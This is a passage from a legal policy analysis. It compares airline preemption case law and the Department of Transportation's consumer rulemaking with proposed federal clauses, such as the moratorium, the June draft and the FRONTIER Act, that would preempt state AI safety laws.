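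The Ninth Circuit's test later helped a passenger suing over an advertisement. Since March 2020 Delta had called itself the world's first carbon-neutral airline because it paid for projects meant to offset its emissions. A customer named Berrin alleged that such offsets could not make an airline carbon-neutral and that she had paid more for her ticket because of the claim. In March 2024 a federal trial judge in California held that the 1978 Act did not preempt her suit, according to *federal preemption for airlines doesn’t extend to Delta’s “carbon neutral” ads*, a legal blog post. The judge reasoned that state law did not require Delta to say anything about carbon, only that whatever it chose to say be true. Delta had not explained how such a rule would significantly affect its fares. The airlines in 1992 had not needed such evidence, but their case was about fare advertisements.

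Berrin's victory was limited. The judge let her damages claim continue but dismissed her two other claims for reasons unrelated to preemption, with permission to amend them. Another court might find the ruling hard to reconcile with the AAdvantage decision, which held that federal law preempted claims under a general fraud statute. The strongest distinction between the cases is that passengers can exchange miles for tickets, while carbon offsets don't change the flight.

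### What could be enforced against an AI developer

No federal statute preempts state AI laws yet, so any comparison with AI companies is an inference from the airline cases. If Congress displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and left only contract and general law, the safety framework that each large developer now has to publish would resemble the AAdvantage terms, because the company wrote the rules itself. A court that enforced those rules would not be imposing a state's idea of safety.

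But AAdvantage members had a contract with American, and the public has none with an AI developer. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model and would then have no agreement to enforce, like WestAir with SkyWest. According to FindLaw, some of the Detroit passengers tried to get around this problem by claiming rights under Northwest's lease with the airport operator, as people the lease was meant to benefit. Victims of an AI system could try the same argument with a contract between the developer and, say, a government agency, but they would first have to find one that includes a safety promise.

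Customers have contracts with developers, but the developer usually drafts them and could leave the framework out or reserve the right to change it at any time. A bank or a government department might have enough bargaining power to insist on including it. Even then, contract damages normally cover only the customer's own loss, which is small if a developer skips testing whether its model helps with biological weapons and nothing goes wrong.

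Laws against deception would do more, if they survived preemption. Under the reasoning in the Delta case, a developer need not promise to test its models, but it must test them if it says it does. California's attorney general is relying partly on deception claims in the pending suit against OpenAI. However, an AI company would have a better argument for preemption than Delta had, because a claim about safety tests describes the product itself. The outcome would depend on the preemption clause, particularly whether it exempted generally applicable laws.

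An AI developer could also avoid liability for deception by saying less. In 1999 the major airlines held off tougher legislation by publishing voluntary customer service commitments. Rosenthal reports that United and US Airways promised to "provide on-time baggage delivery", with no means of enforcement, and that passenger complaints doubled again within a year. Without a state law requiring a detailed framework, a developer could publish something equally vague, or nothing.

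Negligence law is strangers' most promising route because it does not depend on a contract or an advertisement. A victim could argue that the developer was careless and use the developer's framework as evidence of the precautions it thought necessary. The victim would still have to prove that those precautions would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when a criminal made the final decisions. The victim would also have a harder time defeating preemption than Frances Hodges did if the AI statute did not require developers to insure against injury claims. Congress could avoid that uncertainty by stating that negligence suits survive.

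None of these claims would give a state the incident reports, audits and summaries of internal risk that the frontier laws require. A plaintiff's lawyers can demand a company's documents, but usually only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

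## How courts would read the AI preemption clauses

If Congress copied the airline clause into an AI statute, states could not enforce any law "related to" the development of AI, and courts would probably apply the broad test from *Morales*. Proposals from Congress members and the White House have so far used different wording. The moratorium covered state laws "regulating" AI, while the White House framework objected to laws that impose "undue burdens". The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act covered laws "specifically regulating" the development of models, and the FRONTIER Act lists three subjects that states may not regulate.

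No court has interpreted any of these clauses. Judges would have to reason from cases about meat, boats and medical devices, in which the Supreme Court has considered how much a state may regulate indirectly.

### The moratorium and the word "regulating"

The original moratorium barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. The version the House passed by one vote used the longer phrase "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" and exempted state laws imposing criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

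Justice Scalia pointed out in *Morales* that "regulating" is narrower than "related to". A county that refuses a permit for a data center affects AI but does not regulate a model, so the moratorium would not have blocked the refusal. If the moratorium had used "related to" instead, the company seeking the permit could at least have argued that the refusal was preempted.

But the moratorium covered far more subjects. The airline clause protects an airline's prices, routes and services, while the moratorium applied to AI itself, so it covered state laws on chatbots, hiring software and political deepfakes, whatever harm they addressed. However, the moratorium barred states only from enforcing their laws, whereas the airline clause also bars them from enacting laws on the subjects it protects. A state could have passed an AI law in 2026 and enforced it after the ten years ended.

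The main exception allowed requirements that apply in the same way to non-AI systems with comparable functions. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggests that a general law against deceptive practices could therefore still apply to AI. The exception works less well where nothing comparable exists. A state could require both a human radiologist and an AI program to report missed tumors, but a rule that a chatbot must tell users it is not human has no obvious equivalent outside AI.

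### "Undue burden"

The White House framework is a set of recommendations, so its phrase "undue burdens" is not yet statutory language. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* traces the phrase to the constitutional rule against state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, which courts apply even where Congress has not legislated. In the leading case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that they would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court weighed that cost against the benefit to Arizona and struck down the order.

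Just Security points out that the White House's standard keeps the burden side of the *Pike* test but omits the benefit side. A judge applying the standard literally would consider how much a state law burdens AI companies, but not how many people it might protect. The kind of burden also differs, because *Pike* concerned trade between states and the White House's standard concerns the development and use of AI. A law could therefore fail merely because it slowed the adoption of AI.

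Unlike "related to," which depends on a law's subject, "undue burden" depends on its cost. SB 53 probably costs a company with more than $500 million in revenue little, since the major developers already published safety frameworks. It might therefore survive a test based on cost alone, even though Just Security lists laws of this kind as the framework's chief targets. To cover that gap, the White House separately recommended that states should not regulate AI development at all.

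It also wanted to stop states from burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. Just Security gives the example of competitors that feed their data into a shared pricing algorithm. Setting prices is lawful, but software can coordinate them at a speed and scale that existing antitrust law was not designed for. A state rule for the algorithm would restrict an activity that is lawful when people do it.

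### "Specifically regulating" in the June draft

The June draft had a narrower subject. States could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law or regulation "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, expressly including setting training objectives, changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and evaluating whether the model is safe enough to release. Deployment meant making the model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software. The clause exempted generally applicable laws and any law about activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

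Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock considers it narrower than "related to" but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the CAN-SPAM Act, the 2003 federal law on commercial email. "Expressly regulates" calls for a facial test, in which a court looks only at the wording of the state law. CAN-SPAM therefore displaces state statutes that expressly regulate commercial email, except for their bans on deception. But a company can still sue a spammer for trespass, even if the suit stops the messages just as effectively, because trespass law does not mention email.

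A facial test is predictable, but a state can get around it through careful drafting. Courts can prevent this with a functional test, which looks at a law's effect. Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). After an undercover video showed workers abusing cows that could not stand, California barred slaughterhouses from buying or butchering animals that cannot walk or selling their meat. Federal rules allowed a slaughterhouse to keep a pig that could not walk until an inspector decided whether it was fit to eat.

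Federal meat inspection law preempts added state requirements for slaughterhouses. California argued that its sales ban was not such a requirement because selling meat is not part of slaughtering it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it.

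The Court did accept that a state law can reduce a slaughterhouse's business without regulating its operations. It distinguished California's rules from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which keep a whole kind of animal out of the slaughterhouse but do not affect how it handles the animals that arrive.

### Models and AI systems

Bullock expects courts to read the June draft functionally. Under that reading, the draft would preempt a state law that mainly regulated development, or one that a company could realistically comply with only by changing how it develops its models, even if the law was written to cover deployment. He thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of the Texas AI law, a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, and Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act. He is less sure about child-safety laws for chatbots,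 such as Idaho's.

In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson (2026) replies that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "artificial intelligence model" development. The draft defines a model as a set of weights. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model, and its builder may never have trained one. Chilson estimates that developers release dozens of significant new frontier models a year, compared with hundreds of thousands of new AI systems or more. In state laws, "developer" usually means someone who builds a system. Chilson therefore calls the draft's preemption extremely narrow.

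Chilson has the better argument about Idaho, because the draft's exception covers state laws on offering or using AI systems, which describes Idaho's law almost exactly. That law covers whoever offers a conversational AI service to the public, and requires disclosures, procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and protections for minors. An operator can meet these duties with filters, written instructions to the model, account settings or human review, without changing the model's weights. The law also shields a model's developer from liability for violations by another company's service.

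Under a functional test, though, the answer depends on what the technology can do. Bullock's concern is duties that only training can satisfy. If filters were too weak to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, Idaho's duties would be harder to meet without retraining the model, and a company would have a better argument for preemption. Courts might uphold a law one year and find the same law preempted in another, depending on the experts who testify.

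Texas is a closer case. Its law prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Chilson points out that the Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, and concludes that Texas cannot enforce the law against model development. But the attorney general could wait until the system was deployed and then penalize the company for what it had intended while building it. Texas has a stronger argument that its law regulates systems rather than models. It could also compare the law to a ban on slaughtering horses, since it forbids a kind of product without dictating how anyone trains a model. A company that had fine-tuned a model for the prohibited purpose would answer that fine-tuning is development by definition, so a court might let Texas enforce the law against some companies but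 not others. A court may need to limit Colorado's law in the same way, because some of the component suppliers it covers could be model developers.

Fine-tuning, or further training on additional data, also weakens Chilson's larger argument. The frontier models Chilson has in mind cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But the June draft covers "any" model, and a small company can download a model for free and fine-tune it. Preemption would therefore shield more companies than just the frontier labs, though still far fewer than all those that build AI systems.

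The two agree that the draft would displace the three frontier laws, and they broadly agree that it would displace California's training-data law. Trahan's office had listed that law as preempted, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The training-data law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the draft covered more than frontier safety even on the narrower reading.

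Bullock is more worried about laws that states have not written yet. Suppose a state prohibited the release of any model that gives step-by-step help with making a nerve agent. A company that runs the model on its own servers could comply by filtering the answers. A company that publishes the weights would have to change the training, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove a filter. That company could argue that the draft preempts the law, since the draft treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as part of development. The state could respond that the exception covers activities that occur "upon" deployment.

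A court could defend either result. In *National Meat* the justices treated a ban on sales as a regulation of production, but the meat statute had no exception for sales. In *Montgomery* they gave an exception its full ordinary meaning, although the broker complained that this would leave little of the rule. A state would probably have its best chance with a law about what a released model can do, and its worst with one that lists steps to take in training.

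Bullock would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that much of the AI safety community would drop its opposition if the sponsors made this clear.

### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

The sponsors moved close to that in July. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bars a state from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" with respect to three subjects. (Trahan's November summary would turn the clause into a floor, but a compromise that President Trump would sign might well return to wording like July's.)

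The three covered subjects are:

- disclosure by a developer of how it handles catastrophic risks, of its test results on them, or of a model's characteristics where these bear on such risks;
- outside audits and assessments of a developer's handling of catastrophic risks, including any approval that a state requires before release;
- reports by a developer to a government body about safety or security incidents.

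The phrase "with respect to" could be as broad as "related to". Justice Barrett read it in *Montgomery* as "concerning", and Justice Kavanaugh called both phrases elastic. But the clause preempts a state law only if the law both imposes an obligation on developers and concerns one of the three subjects. California's law on training data would probably survive, since the summaries it requires are not about catastrophic risk. A developer might still argue that removing dangerous material from training data is a safety measure, so a summary of the data "relates to" catastrophic risk.

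The part on incidents is the most loosely drafted. The bill ties disclosure and auditing to catastrophic risk throughout, but it covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit. If a state required the developer of a medical chatbot to report dangerous advice to its health department, that requirement could be preempted. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that such drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The state would reply that the heading refers to "frontier AI" incidents, and that the next item, on "other events", does mention catastrophic harm. Kavanaugh's emphasis on context would help the state, but a company could point to the plain words.

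The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. In this section of the bill, a developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that only deploys it. The federal duties apply only to frontier developers, and most of those duties apply only to large ones. The maker of a small medical model would therefore have no duties under the federal rules but could still use the clause against a state's reporting requirement.

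The word "new" is harder to interpret because the bill does not define it. If it refers to time, the clause blocks only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, so the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force. If "new" means additional to the federal duties, states could keep requirements that match the federal ones but could not demand more. State attorneys general could then enforce rules that duplicate federal ones, which the Supreme Court refused to let Texas do with airline fare advertising.

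The sponsors plainly did not intend either result for the three frontier laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary on the bill, reports that the sponsors' summary lists all three among the laws the bill would displace. A judge might give that some weight. But the airlines beat Texas partly because the justices would not let legislative history narrow the statute's plain words. A state could now make the same argument against the sponsors' summary, though Congress could remove the doubt by deleting one word.

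The clause is also narrower than it seems, because all three of its subjects concern information. On a literal reading, it would stop California from requiring a safety report, but a state law that directly required a safeguard or prohibited the release of a dangerous model would not obviously fall under it unless the law depended on outside approval. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive for the same reason. Its requirement that a large developer follow its published framework might survive too, though a court could treat that requirement as inseparable from the disclosure.

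Developers would have two replies. One of the bill's exceptions lets states regulate the use and deployment of AI if they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. A developer would argue that this condition shows what Congress meant to forbid. The argument is weak because an exception normally limits a prohibition rather than extending it. The stronger reply is implied preemption, as in *Geier*. Under the bill, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it. A state that banned the release of a model that passes this test would override a federal balance, much as a jury would have done by holding Honda liable for leaving out an airbag.

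A court is unlikely to infer that voluntary federal guidance leaves no room for state law, because companies are free to ignore the guidance. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) argues that a Senate bill by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation, although it has no preemption clause. But the bill directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help agencies develop best practices that are voluntary.

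The FRONTIER Act's other exceptions are generous. States may regulate how their own governments buy and use AI, and may protect minors from harm caused by AI systems, including through rules on sexual content, self-harm and age verification. The exception for minors has no condition about developers, so a state could apparently use it to require changes to a model's training to protect children. It could not use the deployment exception to require such changes to protect adults.

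### "Generally applicable" laws

The FRONTIER Act also preserves generally applicable laws that do not "target" AI developers, and the June draft and later versions of the moratorium had similar exceptions. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in this context, and little help in earlier cases. The exception clearly doesn't cover a law like SB 53, which applies only to AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It prohibits copying a musician's voice by any technological means, but the legislature passed it because AI had made copying easy.

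The uncertainty is greatest when a state applies a general duty specifically to AI. For example, some states require employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. Just Security notes that the underlying ban on discrimination is general but the audit requirement is not, and that the White House framework leaves open which of the two determines whether the law is preempted. The moratorium would probably have blocked the audit requirement unless the state also required audits of comparable human decisions. The FRONTIER Act handles this example better because states could still regulate companies that only use AI, such as these employers.

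State attorneys general will often want to issue guidelines on how old laws apply to AI, as they did for fare advertising in 1987. An AI developer would argue that such guidelines target AI even though the underlying fraud statute does not. A state would have a better case if it sued under the statute without issuing guidelines, as California's attorney general is doing against OpenAI.

Even then, the remedy could be challenged as preempted. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers any "order" as well as any law, and states often settle consumer cases on terms that require a company to publish information or submit to outside audits. If California won such an order against OpenAI, the company could argue that the order targeted an AI developer on a covered subject, even though the statute was general. California would answer that every court order is addressed to a particular party, so naming OpenAI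 does not make the order specific to AI.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel and his wife sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on such devices beyond the federal ones, but the Riegels argued that the duty of care behind their lawsuit applied to all products and not specifically to medical devices. The Court ruled against them because nothing in the statute exempted a duty just because it was general. The Riegels also cited a federal regulation that exempted state requirements of "general applicability", but the Court found that the regulation did not clearly help them.

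An AI statute with an explicit exception for general law would put an injured person in a stronger position than the Riegels. Just Security warns, however, that companies can tell legislators that existing law already covers AI and then argue in court that it does not. In suits over chatbots and suicide, developers have argued that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe users no duty of care. A state that amended its general law to answer these arguments could lose the exception, because the amended law would single out AI.

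### Five examples under four clauses

The table applies each clause to four state laws and one kind of lawsuit. The first column of results uses a hypothetical clause, which is the airline clause with "AI development" in place of prices, routes and services. The moratorium is the version the House passed.

| State law or claim | "Related to AI development" | Moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
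|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a safety framework | Falls | Falls | Probably falls | Contested: probably falls, but "new" may save it |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Falls | Falls | Probably falls | Contested: probably falls, but "new" may save it |
| Idaho's child-safety duties for chatbots | Contested | Falls | Contested: probably survives | Survives |
| Texas's ban on building systems for illegal deepfakes | Falls | Falls | Contested | Probably survives |
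| Negligence suit against a developer | Contested | Probably survives | Probably survives | Contested for failure to warn; otherwise survives |

Even under the June draft, courts might uphold the two frontier duties. California could argue that publishing a document is not part of development, and that a report due at a model's release concerns deployment. Just Security raises the same question about a law that requires companies to report safety tests but not to run them. A court would probably side with the developer, because the framework mostly covers what a company does before release, and the sponsors offered federal transparency rules in exchange for preempting the state ones.

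The word "new" in the FRONTIER Act creates an extra problem for Illinois. The state passed its audit requirement in 2026, but companies do not have to comply until 2028. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the requirement would be new only if a court counted from the first audit rather than from the passage of the state's statute.

*Rowe* puts Idaho's law at risk under the hypothetical clause. In that case, Maine's rule for tobacco sellers was preempted because of its effect on delivery companies. A developer could argue that Idaho's duties similarly affect how models are trained, because chatbot operators will demand models that behave safely with children. The state would argue that this effect is too remote.

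Whether a negligence suit survives depends partly on how the preemption clause describes what a state may not do. The moratorium and the June draft covered any "law or regulation". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker for not fitting a propeller guard after his wife fell overboard and the propeller killed her. Under federal law, a state could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce a law or regulation" setting its own standards for boat equipment. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit because those words suggested statutes and regulations, not judge-made law. The June draft used nearly the same wording, with "any" in place of "a".

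The airline clause is broader because its phrase "other provision" includes judge-made rules. Under a "related to AI development" clause, a person injured by an AI system would therefore need something like the insurance requirement that helped Frances Hodges proceed with her suit against Delta.

The FRONTIER Act's "other requirement" probably includes negligence law too, given the Court's decision in *Riegel*. A claim that a developer carelessly released a dangerous model would survive preemption because it is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports, and because negligence law is a general law. A claim that the developer failed to warn people is less likely to survive, because a duty to warn is a duty to disclose, and the bill covers disclosures to "any" person about a model's capabilities where they concern catastrophic risk. The injured person would have to rely on the exception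 for general laws, whose limits no court has settled for AI.

Congress could decide most of these doubtful cases in advance. Jung reports that Anthropic wants preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". If Congress wrote that instruction into the statute, it would restore for AI the presumption against preemption that the Supreme Court stopped applying to express clauses in 2016. Idaho and Texas would then have the advantage under the June draft, and California could rely more on the word "new". The instruction would not help where the text is clear, as it was when the moratorium covered every law regulating AI systems.

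## What the Department of Transportation did as the airlines' consumer regulator

When a preemption clause removes a state law, the people that law protected have to rely on whatever the federal government does instead. Airline passengers have had to rely mainly on the Department's rules. McGee told the Senate in 2023 that preemption had effectively left only Congress and the Department to oversee the airlines, so the case for preemption depends heavily on how well the Department has overseen them.

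### The power the Department inherited

Federal law has forbidden airlines to engage in unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. Congress modelled the ban on the one the Federal Trade Commission enforces against most other businesses, and gave the job of enforcing it to the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Commission has no such authority over airlines, so the ban would have had no federal enforcer after the Board closed if Congress had not transferred the power to the Department of Transportation in 1984.

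The provision, now 49 U.S.C. 41712, lets the Secretary of Transportation "decide whether an air carrier" is engaged in an unfair or deceptive practice (quoted in McGee and Sitaraman 2024, *How to Fix Flying*). If the Secretary finds one "after notice and an opportunity for a hearing", the airline must stop. This describes a proceeding against a particular airline, but the Department has also relied on the provision, together with its general power to issue regulations, to write rules for the whole industry. Airlines dispute the Department's authority to do so.

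To make a rule, the Department publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments. Sometimes it first publishes an advance notice, only to ask whether and how it should regulate. After considering the comments, it can issue a final rule and explain its reasons, and an airline that objects can challenge the rule directly in a federal appeals court. The Department can also stop at any of these steps, and nobody can make it finish a rule unless Congress has ordered one.

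### Stranded planes in New York

In the winter of 2006–2007, airlines kept passengers on grounded planes in New York for hours, in some cases without food or water. One of these incidents was an eleven-hour JetBlue wait at Kennedy airport. The state legislature responded with a passenger bill of rights, which took effect on 1 January 2008. Once passengers had waited on board for more than three hours before takeoff, the airline had to provide power for fresh air and lights, empty the toilets' waste tanks, and supply adequate food and drinking water. The law did not give passengers the right to get off the plane.

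The airlines' trade association, now called Airlines for America, had already sued. A federal trial judge upheld New York's law, holding that it was not related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The association appealed, and the Second Circuit ruled for it in *Air Transport Ass'n of America v. Cuomo* on 25 March 2008, when the law had been in force for twelve weeks.

The three appeals judges adopted the Fifth Circuit's broad definition of "service" over the Ninth Circuit's narrower one, which they considered inconsistent with the Supreme Court's decision on Maine's tobacco deliveries five weeks earlier. They also relied on that decision to reject New York's argument that its law protected health. They reasoned that food and water are part of an airline's service whether they are luxuries or necessities, and pointed out that the legislature had used the phrases "electric generation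 service" and "waste removal service".

The judges also worried about what other states might do. They suggested that one could ban soda on flights leaving its airports and another could require allergen-free meals. At least nine other states were actually considering laws on long ground delays, and all nine bills contained the same basic duties as New York's. Following *Morales*, the judges held that this similarity made no difference. They called New York's goals laudable and the circumstances behind the law deplorable, but concluded that "only the federal government has the authority" to pass such a law.

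The federal government had not yet used that authority. The Department had published a first notice in November 2007, after New York passed its law, and the judges mentioned the notice as a possible source of uniform standards. In December 2008, in the last weeks of the Bush administration, the Department published a fuller draft that would have let each airline choose its own time limit. After more widely reported strandings in the summer of 2009, the Department, by then under President Obama, published a final rule on 30 December 2009 that set the limit at three hours for domestic flights. The rule took effect on 29 April 2010.

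Passengers therefore waited 25 months after the court's decision, and more than three years after the New York incidents, for a binding limit. Those who left from smaller airports or flew abroad waited until August 2011. In the meantime, the Department did not require airlines to hand out water on stranded planes, and New York had no power to require it. A gap that long in frontier AI regulation would cover several generations of models.

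The federal rule made one important improvement on the law it replaced by letting passengers get off the plane. Airlines also had to provide food and water after two hours and keep the toilets working. The rule exempted planes with fewer than 30 seats, and airlines could keep passengers aboard past the limit for reasons of safety, security or air traffic control. A violation could cost an airline up to $27,500 per passenger.

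### What the three-hour limit did

Tarmac delays of more than three hours nearly disappeared after the rule took effect. GAO's *Airline Passenger Protections* (2011) reports 693 in the year before and 20 in the year after. But airlines had warned that they would cancel flights rather than risk a fine, and GAO found signs that they did. It compared cancellations in May to September of 2009 and 2010, adjusting for weather and other causes. Flights still at the gate were 24% more likely to be cancelled in 2010 than in 2009, and flights that had been on the tarmac for two to three hours were more than three times as likely. GAO described this as a correlation, since two summers can differ in ways the adjustment doesn't capture.

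The Department disagreed. In January 2014 it announced that a study it had commissioned found relatively little effect on cancellations (*News Digest DOT 09-14*, 2014). Congress had meanwhile told the Department's internal auditors to look into the matter, and they criticized the study. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Effects of the Tarmac Delay Rule on Flight Cancellations and Delays* (2016) explains that the study counted a cancellation as caused by the rule only if the flight had already waited at least two hours. It would have missed flights cancelled at the gate because a storm was coming, which is what critics had predicted airlines would do. The study also did not account for weather.

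The auditors used data from late 2005 to the end of 2014. The rule covered nearly every flight, so they had no unaffected group to compare. They chose the 10% of flights that had the most long tarmac delays before the rule, since those flights had the most reason to change, and combined the other flights into an artificial comparison group that had behaved like them until 2010. Any gap between the two groups after that should be the rule's effect.

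They found that the rule raised cancellations for three years, until April 2013, but not afterwards. Among the flights that had most often waited two hours or more, the cancellation rate rose by 0.56 percentage points from about 3.4%. That is roughly seven extra cancellations a day, or 2,500 a year, compared with about 670 fewer delays of more than three hours. This comparison slightly understates the rule's benefit because it leaves out the drop in shorter waits. The share of flights that spent at least two hours on the tarmac fell by 70%.

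The auditors' estimate is too low if airlines also cancelled more of the flights in the comparison group. Their figures on delays are purely descriptive, and the 20% fall in air traffic between 2007 and 2014 must have reduced delays. Still, the longest delays dropped sharply as soon as the Department announced the rule, which the fall in traffic alone would not explain.

Yan, Vaze and colleagues, a team from Dartmouth and MIT, were more critical. They applied the rule to a reconstruction of flights in 2007 and estimated how late passengers would have reached their destinations. According to Dartmouth Engineering's summary, each minute of waiting on the tarmac that the rule saved a passenger added about three minutes of delay overall, mostly because passengers on cancelled flights had to rebook. But 2007 was an unusually bad year, and a minute in a terminal is much easier to bear than a minute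 on a plane with an overflowing toilet. The rule probably did what the Department wanted, though airlines took about three years to eliminate the extra cancellations.

### Overbooking and voluntary promises

The rules on overbooking are older than deregulation. Airlines sell more seats than they have because some passengers don't turn up, and the Board had long required them to compensate people they turned away. In 1978 it told airlines to ask for volunteers first and set a $400 maximum on compensation for passengers turned away against their will. The Department kept that maximum until 2008, by which time prices had more than tripled. It doubled the maximum that year and raised it to $1,300 in 2011, with regular increases for inflation after that. Some airline officials told GAO that the higher payments had raised their costs.

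Neither the Board nor the Department had clearly forbidden airlines to remove passengers who were already seated. In April 2017 security officers dragged David Dao off a United Airlines plane in Chicago because the airline wanted his seat for its own staff. Congress banned such removals the next year.

The Department was even slower to act on the customer service commitments that airlines made in 1999, which had helped them avoid tougher legislation. It left these commitments voluntary for a decade. The 2009 rule that set the tarmac limit required each airline to adopt a customer service plan and follow it, and a 2011 rule set some minimum contents for these plans. Airlines still mostly decide how much to promise.

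### Advertised fares

Airlines have been required to advertise the full fare since 1984, according to the National Consumers League (2026), which filed comments with six other groups. But the Department let airlines list many government taxes and fees separately, so a passenger could see a low fare in large type and the rest of the price further down. The Department ended this practice in 2011 by requiring the total to be the most prominent price. Spirit Airlines and others challenged the change, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2012.

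The attorneys general had included almost the same requirement in their 1987 guidelines, which the Supreme Court stopped Texas from enforcing. Passengers got something similar only in 2012, when the new federal rule took effect. This is the clearest case in which the states would have acted first, by more than twenty years.

On 1 July 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed weakening its full-fare rule by letting airlines display taxes and fees as prominently as the total, in *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026). It is also considering full repeal, which would let airlines advertise only the base fare at first, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comment on Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026). The consumer groups strongly oppose any weakening. Southwest, one of the largest airlines, provisionally opposed full repeal, according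 to AirlineGeeks' *DOT Proposal Could Change How Air Fares Are Advertised* (2026). If Congress had set only a minimum standard in 1978, a state that disliked the proposal could keep a full-fare rule of its own.

### What counts as unfair, and the rule on fees

The Department applied the words "unfair" and "deceptive" without defining them in a regulation until December 2020, in the last weeks of President Trump's first term. It took the definitions from the Federal Trade Commission. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer, acting reasonably, about something that matters to the purchase.

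The 2020 rule also made it harder for the Department to regulate. When the Department proposed a rule that Congress had not ordered, opponents could ask for a hearing on disputed facts. These procedures have been less durable than the rule's definitions. The Biden administration loosened them in 2022, and in October 2025 the second Trump administration proposed to bring them back in the Department of Transportation's *Procedures in Regulating and Enforcing Unfair or Deceptive Practices* (2025).

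The Department's most ambitious use of the power under President Biden was an April 2024 rule that would have required airlines and travel agents to show the charges for bags and for changing or cancelling a ticket as soon as they quoted a fare. Six airlines and several trade groups sued, and in July the Fifth Circuit suspended the rule before it took effect. According to Reed Smith's *Fifth Circuit stays DOT rule on disclosure of ancillary service fees*, the judges thought the statute probably allowed the Department to decide that a practice was unfair and stop it, but not to prescribe in advance how airlines must design their websites.

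A second panel of the same court took a different view in January 2025. Skift's *Appeals Court Blocks Airline Junk Fee Rule* (2025) reports that the judges accepted the Department's authority but found that it had broken the rules on public comment. The Department had justified the rule with data from a study it published only after comments had closed. According to Reuters' *Major air carriers challenge ruling on Biden airline fee rules*, the airlines had won on procedure but asked the full court to reconsider the ruling on authority. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already urged the court to hold that the Department could not issue this kind of rule.

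All seventeen Fifth Circuit judges who heard the case then struck down the fee rule on 3 February 2026, in *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026). By then the Department's lawyers had conceded the error, agreed that the court should cancel the rule, and said the Department would be "happy to start all over again". Judge Catharina Haynes, who had written the January 2025 opinion, observed that the Department was now "an agency under a different president".

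The court left open the question of the Department's authority, and the full court's review vacated the earlier ruling in the Department's favor. The next administration that wants a broad rule on airline fees will therefore face a serious legal risk. A state legislature could have defined an unfair practice without federal permission or a comment period, but the airline clause would have preempted its law.

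### Refunds and compensation for delays

An airline that cancels a flight owes a refund to any passenger who decides not to travel. The Department had long treated a refusal to pay as an unfair practice, but it had never defined a cancellation or said how long a delay had to be before a refund was due. During the pandemic this left passengers with unpaid refunds that McGee put at $10 billion. In April 2024 the Department required automatic refunds for cancelled flights and for delays of at least three hours on domestic flights or six on international ones.

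Congress wrote a refund duty into the FAA Reauthorization Act a few weeks later, on 16 May, and the Department adjusted its rule to match in the Federal Register's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections (2024 FAA Reauthorization)* (2024). Because the duty is in a statute, a new administration cannot repeal it the way it could repeal a rule that rests on the Department's own judgment.

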